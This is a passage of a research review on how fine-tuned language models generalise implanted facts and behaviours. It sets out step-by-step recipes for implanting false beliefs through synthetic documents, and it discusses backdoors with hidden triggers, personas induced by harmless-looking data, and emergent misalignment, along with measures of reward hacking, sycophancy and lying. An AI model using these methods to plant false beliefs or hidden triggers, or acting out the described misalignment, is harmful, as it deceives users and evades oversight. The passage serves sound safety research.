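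The claim can also become circular if researchers infer that a model had reusable structure because what it learned spread to new questions. Mehri and Schütze avoid this by measuring the structure before fine-tuning, which lets them predict which relations will support new learning. Wang and colleagues' account does not allow such a prediction for the functions puzzle, because the vectors found by training looked so different from the one the team could construct in advance.

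## Belief implantation: a false fact taught through many documents

Fine-tuning on sufficiently varied text can make a model use a false fact in loosely related tasks and defend it when challenged. Synthetic document fine-tuning does this with thousands of generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Safety researchers want to use the method in tests that require a model to be wrong about its situation, such as mistaking an evaluation for real use. The method also helps explain why new facts so often stay tied to their training form, since most experiments teach each fact in a few dozen short sentences.

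### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they took these steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences.
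2. Have a language model list types of document that could exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type and write them.
3. Have a model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a short tag at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune the model on 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages as plain text, leaving the tag out of the loss.

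The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim gets roughly 20 million tokens. By comparison, *The Reversal Curse* used thirty sentences for each celebrity.

Paraphrases repeat one association in different words, while varied documents use the claim in different contexts. A baking textbook, a kitchen safety guide and an oven review might all assume an oven temperature of 450°F, so the model has to predict the temperature, or something that follows from it, from different text in each.

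To separate variety from quantity, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety had little effect on scores for direct questions about the claim but greatly improved scores for questions about its consequences. The paraphrases were several paragraphs long and mentioned some consequences, so one-sentence paraphrases would probably have done worse.

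Making the documents look realistic mattered much less than the researchers had reason to expect. They started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context, referred to it vaguely or contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a model fix one kind of fault at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with the universe context and stated its content directly, and far less when they were made to look realistic. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic.

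Models usually came to believe the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as training on a large set for the same number of steps. Less plausible claims needed more varied documents. One such claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that reviewers then skip. Belief in it fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

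### Documents, prompts and direct edits

The researchers compared document training with two methods that take less computation. For prompting, a strong model wrote twenty system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best one for each claim. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer so that the model associates a subject with a new object. To apply it, they broke each universe context into one-sentence changes, such as replacing 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes.

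They say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like knowledge from pretraining. To see whether the model used the claim, they gave it three kinds of prompt that did not ask about the claim directly:

- practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven
- questions about consequences, such as safety rules for commercial kitchens
- rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment

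Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. Models used the claim after prompting and after document training, but usually not after direct editing. Document training worked even though the tasks looked nothing like the documents. For example, training a model on documents about a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

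The scores leave out answers the judge called ambiguous. On the practical tasks, the judge was told to choose "ambiguous" whenever in doubt, so a high score does not show how often a model wrote a generic answer.

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, although they rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model corrected the error. Document training also preserved false beliefs best when models had to criticise a text containing the claim or argue with another model over four turns.

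Longer reasoning didn't help the models find the errors. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, on six claims and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. When asked about cakes, its reasoning included the common advice to bake at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning does not currently reward models for questioning what they have learned.

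Evidence in the prompt had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the false one dropped sharply. But when the search returned the false account, the original model also accepted it, though it had previously answered correctly. Search results strongly influence models' answers, so the drop doesn't show that document training in particular leaves weak beliefs.

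### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew. The last column of the table shows whether a probe could identify the implanted claims as false from the model's internal states. The probe test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of claim | Example | After document training | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
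| Event after the model's training data ends | A rising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | Used and defended, but the original model often leaned the same way | Missed all five |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Used and defended | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Used and mostly defended | Detected |
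| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Used less, and often abandoned under challenge | Detected |

The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. On most tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims.

A model's use of an implanted fact can depend on the question format, even after very varied training. The model taught the false gravity law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. This is presumably because the law conflicts with so much else the model learned in pretraining.

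### Facts placed in the prompt

Document training needs a new run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any claim inside a special tag in the system prompt as its own knowledge. Each training example had a claim in the tag, followed by a document that assumed the claim was true, and the loss covered only the document. They then put new claims in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

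An answer counted as showing belief only if it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave such answers 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, using more than about 100 documents per claim brought little further gain.

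Training on some claims therefore helped the model with others, unlike training on reversed facts. But here the new claim is in the prompt, so the model does not have to store it in its weights or retrieve it from them. The result shows that training can change how a model treats information in its prompt, but provides little evidence about whether learned facts stay tied to their training form.

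On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about one claim, but in practical tasks it named the prompt as its source far more often. It did worst on events after its training data ends, which were the easiest for Slocum and colleagues. Sutradhar and Roger think the model attributes such a claim to the prompt because it knows nothing else about the event. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on about 90% of claims but mentioned the prompt in at least 80% of answers, so it was mostly just following the tag.

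Belief was also weaker under pressure. The researchers asked about a claim, replied that reliable sources contradicted it, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model asserted the claim throughout in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about one claim did so more often.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning the prompt raised the figure from 47% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training targeted their measure of belief. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claims more strongly.

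### Is the model playing along?

A model that defends a false claim may be playing the part of someone who believes it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain that this is hard to rule out because models often take a description of a situation as an invitation to write fiction. When a prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, it wrote its reply with stage directions, and it almost always dropped such roles when told to stop role-playing. But when a prompt simply stated that Gemini was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very difficult to make the model give up that identity. The researchers think this prompt changed what the model believed about itself.

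Training on documents does not avoid the problem, because researchers still have to ask the model questions to find out whether it believes the claim. Slocum and colleagues ran several controls to address this:

- They told the original model to pretend that the false account was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning, which barely affected the models trained on documents.
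- They set up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model abandoned subtle claims and false accounts of past events much more often than the trained models did.
- They trained a model on chats in which the system prompt said the claims were false and told it to pretend otherwise. Without that prompt, the model showed no belief in the claims.

The last control is the most informative because it shows what training on pretence produces. Labelling the documents as false had a very different effect. Each document began with a warning that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false, yet belief fell only for the obvious falsehoods. The original model could recognise the warnings when asked about them. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique made no difference.

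These controls make deliberate pretence unlikely for the more plausible claims, but they cannot rule out a role that the model takes up without instruction and never drops. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that the belief predicts its behaviour. By this standard, a role that the model kept up in every possible test would be a belief, which partly answers the worry. But real tests cover only some situations, and their results can depend heavily on which ones are chosen, as with the model that used the false law of gravity in one format and rejected it in another.

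### What probes can answer

A model's internal states might show what it believes when its answers are ambiguous, so Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to the implanted claims and the facts they replaced. After document training, the probe usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the implanted claim was obviously false. It did the same for prompted models, even though those models abandoned the claims under pressure, so a probe of this kind evidently cannot distinguish a firm belief from a temporary one.

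In their harder test, the researchers taught one model twenty false and twenty true facts through documents, and also used twenty facts it had not been trained on in this way. They trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one of these sixty subjects, then tested it on the one left out. Because some of the documents taught true facts, the probe could not succeed merely by detecting synthetic training text. This probe, the one in the table, missed the most plausible claims.

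A probe's ability to detect an implanted fact also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers broke down a similar probe into more interpretable features and found that it responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to whether something seemed normal. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than web text did, so the probe may have picked up a quirk of the writing.

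Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into the words it makes more likely in the output. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". Just after reading a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.01 for a true claim. After training on tagged claims, the model averaged 0.01 for both kinds of claim.

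This looks like belief, but the same model held its position in fewer than half of the conversations with push-back. The count while it answered also did not predict which claims it would defend (correlation 0.03). Training had also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less likely to flag falsehoods in its prompt generally, whatever it believed about a particular claim.

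Smith and colleagues add that a probe can work only if the model represents belief or deception consistently, and nobody knows whether it must. Probes can show whether a particular classifier scores an implanted claim like a known fact, but not whether the model is only pretending to believe it. Tests that challenge the model on the claim remain better evidence of that.

### What else the documents teach

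Training on many documents about one claim also affects answers on other subjects. Without the tag and the ordinary web pages, the models trained by Slocum and colleagues mentioned the claim much more often in distantly related contexts. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one. The tag and web pages reduced this spread but did not eliminate it. The spread resembles what Sun and colleagues found with vermilion, which carried over to sand and skin.

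Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The original model gave a probability of about 1%, while 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false claim, gave an average of 34%. These models had learned a claim and had also become more willing to believe that invented things exist, which is closer to a disposition than to a single learned fact.

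### Thin data or a property of facts

The strongest evidence that facts stay tied to their training form when the training data lacks variety is the experiment that varied the documents but kept their number at 40,000. The results from reworded and shuffled biographies in pretraining also support this. A model can evidently use a new fact in contexts very different from its training text, as long as that text uses the fact in many ways.

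Some of this use may be recall. The universe contexts state consequences of each claim, so the documents may contain answers to some of the test questions. The added inferences in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment probably contained such answers too. Recall is less likely to explain the answers in other languages or the estimate about distant planets.

Training a model on varied documents also does not show that it can reverse a fact. News articles and textbooks mention the parts of a claim in different orders, so the model may never need to reverse anything. A fair test would train a model on thousands of varied documents that always name the composer before the work, then ask who wrote the work. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed at inverse search even with five shuffled biographies per person, which suggests that variety alone would not be enough.

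## Facts that become conduct and conduct that becomes self-description

A model that learns how a chatbot behaves can start to behave that way itself, though the effect is often weak. Training a model to behave in a certain way can also change how it describes itself. Some of the largest changes in behaviour come from training data that suggests something about the speaker, such as what century they live in or whether they tell the truth.

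### From a description to a behaviour

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their responses. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a new question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would.

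After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring of one task. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the score to 17%. Replacing a tenth of the copies with paraphrases was enough to beat the untrained model.

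The researchers also tried to teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour by adding three more chatbots to the training data, with both descriptions and examples of their behaviour. Without paraphrases, these examples didn't help the model with the other seven chatbots.

Models were much better at recalling a description than at acting on it. When given new prompts, even the smallest models learned to say what a chatbot does, but they improved less at doing it themselves. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions, but they were also better at the tasks when the description was in the prompt, so part of the gain from size comes from skill at the tasks themselves.

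The test was harder when the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant", because the model had to combine two training documents, and the best score was 9%. For one prompt, though, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the documents.

GPT-3 could already do all seven tasks, so the description only had to select an existing ability. Berglund and colleagues say a tougher test would use tasks that do not appear in pretraining.

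### A fact that led to a habit

In another experiment, a fact led a model to a behaviour that then no longer depended on it. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 on the chatbot descriptions, and a second copy on the same data without the documents about Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The prompt named Pangolin and asked in English for a film review. The reward was

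reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the reply is in German

The copy that was not trained on the Pangolin documents wrote increasingly positive reviews but never found the bonus for German, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. The other copy was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. The two copies differed in less than 10% of their fine-tuning data, and the researchers repeated the comparison over 50 runs. Because the researchers chose which copy was trained on the Pangolin documents, the comparison is good evidence that the documents caused the difference.

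The model had needed the fact to discover the rewarded behaviour, but after reinforcement learning it tended to reply in German even when the prompt named chatbots other than the one the fact described.

### Statements against examples

In the chatbot experiments, nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested what happens when a statement conflicts with a pattern of examples.

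In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 24 example conversations in which the assistant always refused to advise on problems with body parts and always advised on broken objects. The training data also included statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts that did not appear in the examples, such as the ear, and statements that it should refuse questions about certain objects. Each kind of statement came in 200 phrasings.

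The researchers compared this model with one trained on the examples alone. For a statement that calls for advice, the effect is

effect = log [P(advice) ÷ P(refusal)] with the statements − log [P(advice) ÷ P(refusal)] without them

For a statement that calls for refusal, they reversed the sign, so a positive number always means the model moved toward the statement. They averaged the results over twenty runs, each with a different choice of body parts and objects.

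The average effect was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9. Meinke and Evans describe this as a rise in the probability of advice from 1% to 3%, but their formula gives a rise from 1% to only about 1.8%. Either way, the model almost always followed the examples.

A second task let the researchers test more models. The examples were short profiles of teachers in which, for instance, 80% of the teachers in European countries were men and 80% of those in African countries were women. The statements then said that almost all teachers in some other country, such as Italy, were women. A model could pass this test by merely linking the word "Italy" with the word "female", without using the statement's meaning, so the researchers also ran several variations. The table shows the effect for three of the six models.

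| Test | GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the country in the statements | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names the country's capital | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statements name only cities, prompt names the country | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | not tested | not tested | 0.87 |

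Nearly all the effects in the full set of results were statistically significant. They usually shrank when the researchers removed a shared word, so word association probably explains part of them. But some of the effect remained after each change, which suggests that the models also used the meaning of the statements.

An effect of 0.52 would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%, while a model that fully followed the statements would give about 90%. Model size made surprisingly little difference. The largest GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its effect was less than twice as large. Llama 2, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-3, showed a larger effect than either.

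Examples therefore influenced behaviour much more than statements did, which is one reason to expect dispositions to spread more easily than facts. A model can extend a pattern of refusing questions about body parts to a new body part without recalling anything specific, but to follow a statement it has to recall the statement about that body part and act on it.

### From a behaviour to a name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the Pangolin test by showing a model the behaviour and asking for the name. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, an Albatross that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then prompted the model with conversations in which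 the assistant behaved like one of the three, and asked the model its name and how it behaved.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any examples, and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It could not reliably name either of the other chatbots from their behaviour, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed on all three chatbots.

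One success in three is limited evidence of inference. Imran and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The model might work out that the replies fit a description and then recall the name attached to it, or training might have placed the name and the behaviour so close together in the model's internal states that one activates the other. They propose asking which chatbot would not have written the replies, since association alone would not be enough to answer that.

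Their second experiment tested whether a description makes a behaviour easier to learn. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more and more words that begin with vowels. The copy that had read the descriptions used such words about half the time after four rounds, while a copy that had not read them took all seven to reach that level. GPT-4o mini showed no such difference.

The second copy had no earlier fine-tuning, which weakens the comparison. Training on the descriptions also made the first copy's answers shorter, and the researchers do not know how this affected the results. Training the second copy on descriptions of unrelated chatbots would have been a fairer control.

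GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often during the first two rounds. After that, it used the name less and less often, apart from one spike, even as it behaved more like Axolotl. By the sixth round, it used the name less often than before the training began. The researchers think it may have been forgetting the descriptions, since the later rounds did not repeat them.

### Describing a trained behaviour

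Models can sometimes describe a behaviour they have learned only from examples. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious economic decisions, and on conversations in which the model tried to get the user to say a certain word. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could describe it afterwards, in multiple-choice questions and in their own words. They could also attribute different behaviours to different personas. This resembles the functions puzzle, except that the hidden fact is about the model itself.

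The models had limits similar to those of models that recall facts. *Tell me about yourself* also tested models with a backdoor, which made them behave unexpectedly only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, but they could not normally state the trigger.

A model may not need to examine itself to produce a description like this. The steering vector that Wang and colleagues linked to words such as "cautious" could both make a model choose the safer option and make it more likely to call itself "cautious". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) supports this explanation by reporting that one steering vector can reproduce most of the effect. It also finds that each kind of behaviour has its own representation, so there is no sign that models have a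 general ability to report on themselves.

If the vector only made certain words more likely, though, a model with two personas should not be able to identify which persona has which behaviour. A useful test would be to ask a model trained on cautious choices whether AI models in general are cautious. If it describes them as cautious as often as it describes itself that way, its self-description is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

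### Whose behaviour does a model describe?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied this kind of control to behaviour that nobody had specially trained. They used nine evaluations to measure how often models showed behaviours such as sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they measured for each academic subject how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and checked whether it could tell which subjects would have higher rates. They tested nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without reasoning.

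The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A perfect prediction would score 1, but noise in the measurements lowers the highest achievable score.

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Average of what other models predict about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
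| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking a model about itself had no advantage over asking about AI agents in general. Each model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. When the researchers gave a model its own past results, another model given the same record predicted its behaviour better. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average behaviour of the other models, which requires no questions to the model under test.

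These low scores could mean that models all behave alike, leaving each model little to know about itself in particular. The researchers estimated that only about 10% of the reliable variation in reward hacking was specific to each model. For one of the evaluations in which models act as agents, the figure was about 97%, so models did differ there in ways they could have known about.

Asking about the model itself did change the answers in one way. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points below when they saw the questions. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing the test results, so they treat it as descriptive. The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better at describing themselves than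 smaller ones, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out a small improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them and repeat it when asked about themselves. This can't explain the results of *Tell Me About Yourself*, in which models trained on opposite choices described themselves in opposite ways. Those models had to name a direction in which fine-tuning had just pushed them strongly, while the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study had to predict how their ordinary behaviour would vary across many situations.

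The researchers also disagree about what counts as a fair control. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they outperformed other models trained on the same data, which they took as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar consider the average behaviour of many models a stronger baseline than one model trained on a limited record. They also note that the earlier work tested predictions about single prompts, while theirs tested predictions about rates across many prompts.

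Researchers fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the gains were narrow. Training on behaviour rates helped the models predict rates from a description, but not from the exact questions. Training on single prompts helped them predict their responses to single prompts, but not their broader tendencies. Self-knowledge taught this way seems to stay tied to its training form, much as an invented fact does. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before fine-tuning.

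### Harmless facts that imply a speaker

Fine-tuning on facts can also change how a model behaves, even when the facts don't describe any behaviour. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. It then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

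This can be seen as inference from scattered clues. No training example gives the speaker's era, but old bird names are more likely to come from someone writing in the 19th century. In *Connecting the Dots*, the hidden fact was about a city or a function, so it affected only answers about that city or function. A hidden fact about the speaker can affect every answer, so it acts like a disposition.

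In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each was harmless, and none was enough on its own to identify him. This led the model to take on his persona and give harmful answers on other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists such facts among several kinds of harmless-looking data that can cause emergent misalignment. A filter that checks one example at a time would be unlikely to remove any of these facts.

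The third experiment used the *Terminator* films, whose title character is a villain in the first and good in the sequels. Betley and colleagues trained a model only on the good behaviour from the sequels. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved badly. No training example showed this behaviour, so it presumably came from what the model had learned about the films in pretraining.

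In all three experiments, the researchers chose the training data and saw the behaviour change, so the data almost certainly caused the change. It is less certain that this happens because the model infers a speaker. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of such broad effects as contested. Some researchers attribute them to a persona that fine-tuning strengthens, others to the intent or context that the data implies, and others to the training process itself.

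### Training on answers the model knows are wrong

If a model knows that an answer is false, the answer can also suggest something about the speaker. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on harmless false answers makes a model misaligned, and whether the effect depends on how strongly the model disbelieves those answers.

They used questions about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. For each subject, they built a scale of wrongness:

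1. Instruct the model to write a wrong answer to each question.
2. Have it rewrite the answer three times, making it more wrong each time.
3. Have another model rate all the answers from 1 to 10 for wrongness.
4. Sort them into five sets, from the least to the most wrong.
5. Remove the instructions and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set, with a further copy trained on correct answers for comparison.

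The question was where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. One answer in the first set was Madrid, and one in the fifth set was that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

The researchers trained their main model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, on wrong answers in one subject, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to that subject. It gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the least wrong maths answers and more than 60% of the time after training on the most wrong. The same pattern appeared in all four subjects and in two other models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4. Within each subject, the correlation between how strongly the original model disbelieved the answers and how misaligned the trained model became was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

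A damaged model can look misaligned because its answers stop making sense, so the researchers tested the models' general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. Both held up fairly well, with small losses after some of the trivia and cooking training. Unlike misalignment, these losses did not grow as the training data became more wrong.

Domingues and colleagues point out that the measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. The rise from 4% to 60% is meaningful because the researchers used the same measure throughout, but comparing the 60% with a figure from another study may mislead.

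After training, the models gave wrong answers to new questions, about as wrong as those in their training data. But when shown the correct answer among several wrong ones, they still gave it the highest probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this an internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

### One false fact, taught in two ways

Developers rarely train a model on absurd answers, but they do update facts, and an update can contradict what the model has learned. The researchers therefore taught the model one false claim at a time. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the model already clearly believed, including the result of the Brexit referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. The other eight were events after its training data ended, so it had no belief about them to contradict.

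For each fact, they wrote 120 questions of many kinds, from school newsletter items to travel plans, and had the model answer them under three different instructions:

- In the true version, the instructions described the real events.
- In the instructed version, they told the model to answer incorrectly on this subject, based on a stated false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- In the immersive version, they described a world in which the false claim was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

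The fine-tuning data contained only the questions and answers, not the instructions, so any difference between the two false versions had to come from how the answers were written.

The researchers then measured how much of the true belief had survived, using a probe that scores statements for truth:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated prompts

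A value well above zero means that the model's internal states still favour the truth, and a value below zero means that they favour the false claim. Every model stated the false claim when asked about the subject. Among those trained on the instructed version, misalignment rose with surviving belief (correlation 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other). Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. The researchers excluded Pluto when they compared the two versions and still report 0.96 for the instructed one, so the 0.96 given here may also exclude it.

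Models trained on the immersive version were less misaligned for all 12 facts on the first set of questions. On the second set, they were less misaligned for 11 of the 12, and the two versions tied for a fact about mitochondria. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost zero for three others. Most models trained on the immersive version also favoured the false claim internally.

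Methods for screening training data did not identify the more harmful version. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false dataset, and a language model judging harm flagged at most 1.25%, although both flagged more than 75% of bad medical advice. The researchers also compared the data with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal states that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. The vectors detected falsehood in both false versions at similar levels, so they could not predict how misaligned the model would become.

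A simple word-count classifier could tell the two versions apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody has identified what in the answers makes one version more harmful.

### What belief explains

The researchers varied how wrong the answers were and which instructions produced them, so their experiments show that both affect misalignment. They only measured belief, before and after training, so their evidence linking it to misalignment is correlational. Another possible explanation is that the model learns to act like someone who deceives or mocks the user, because very wrong answers, or answers written under instructions to mislead, sound like that person. Its surviving belief in the truth would then be a side effect.

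Surviving belief also does not fully predict misalignment. At the same level of surviving belief, the immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed one, so something else about the answers must matter.

The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the wrongness experiment, as the training answers became more wrong, misalignment increased and the probe separated true answers from false ones less. Across the 12 facts, misalignment was highest where the probe separated them most. The researchers call both patterns inconsistency, but the first is between the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities, and the second is between the probe and the model's answers. If the probe measures belief, the two experiments seem to relate belief to misalignment in opposite ways. Slocum and colleagues found that a similar probe could not distinguish a firm belief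 from a temporary one, which is another reason for caution.

A stronger test would vary what the model believes while keeping the training answers the same. Researchers could first train one copy of a model on documents that make it believe a false claim, then fine-tune that copy and an unmodified one on the same false answers. If disbelief causes the misalignment, the copy that already believes the claim should become less misaligned.

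Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test training on documents. Their explanation predicts that such training is safer for plausible claims than for obvious falsehoods, which models accept less fully.

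## Training behind a cue: do facts leak less than dispositions?

In most experiments, dispositions spread further from their training data than facts do. But dispositions also depend on context, and some models seem harmless until a prompt resembles the data that made them harmful. No published experiment seems to have trained facts and dispositions behind the same cue to compare them. Facts may be more tied to their context, or they may only look that way because researchers teach and score facts and dispositions differently.

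### How far a disposition can travel

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) first reported emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a lesson on security.

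Emergent misalignment is the main evidence that dispositions generalize further than facts. Training a model only on code changed its answers about politics and medicine, whereas GPT-3, after training on thirty wordings of a fact, could not even state it in reverse. The training data need not be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) caused emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not cause it.

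Context mattered even in the original experiment. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment*, the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked the coding context. A simple ratio expresses how much of a trained behaviour leaks out when the cue is missing:

leakage = (score without the cue − baseline) ÷ (score with the cue − baseline)

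The baseline is the model's score before training. Leakage is 0 if the behaviour appears only with the cue and 1 if the cue makes no difference. Assuming a baseline near zero, GPT-4o's leakage was about 20 ÷ 65, or 0.31. Even in this case, the best-known example of a disposition that spreads, the behaviour was about three times as strong in its training context as outside it.

### Misalignment that fades with distance

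If misalignment were a general change of character, it should affect all questions about equally. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on six open models and four harmful datasets, in twelve combinations:

1. They collected 822 prompts that people had put to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way.
2. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt and compared it with the average state for the training prompts.
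3. They fine-tuned the model on the harmful data.
4. They had another model score each reply from 0 to 100 for how evil it was.

Replies were less evil when prompts were further from the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers correlated averages over groups of up to twenty prompts and reported the layer with the best result. But the pattern held across many layers.

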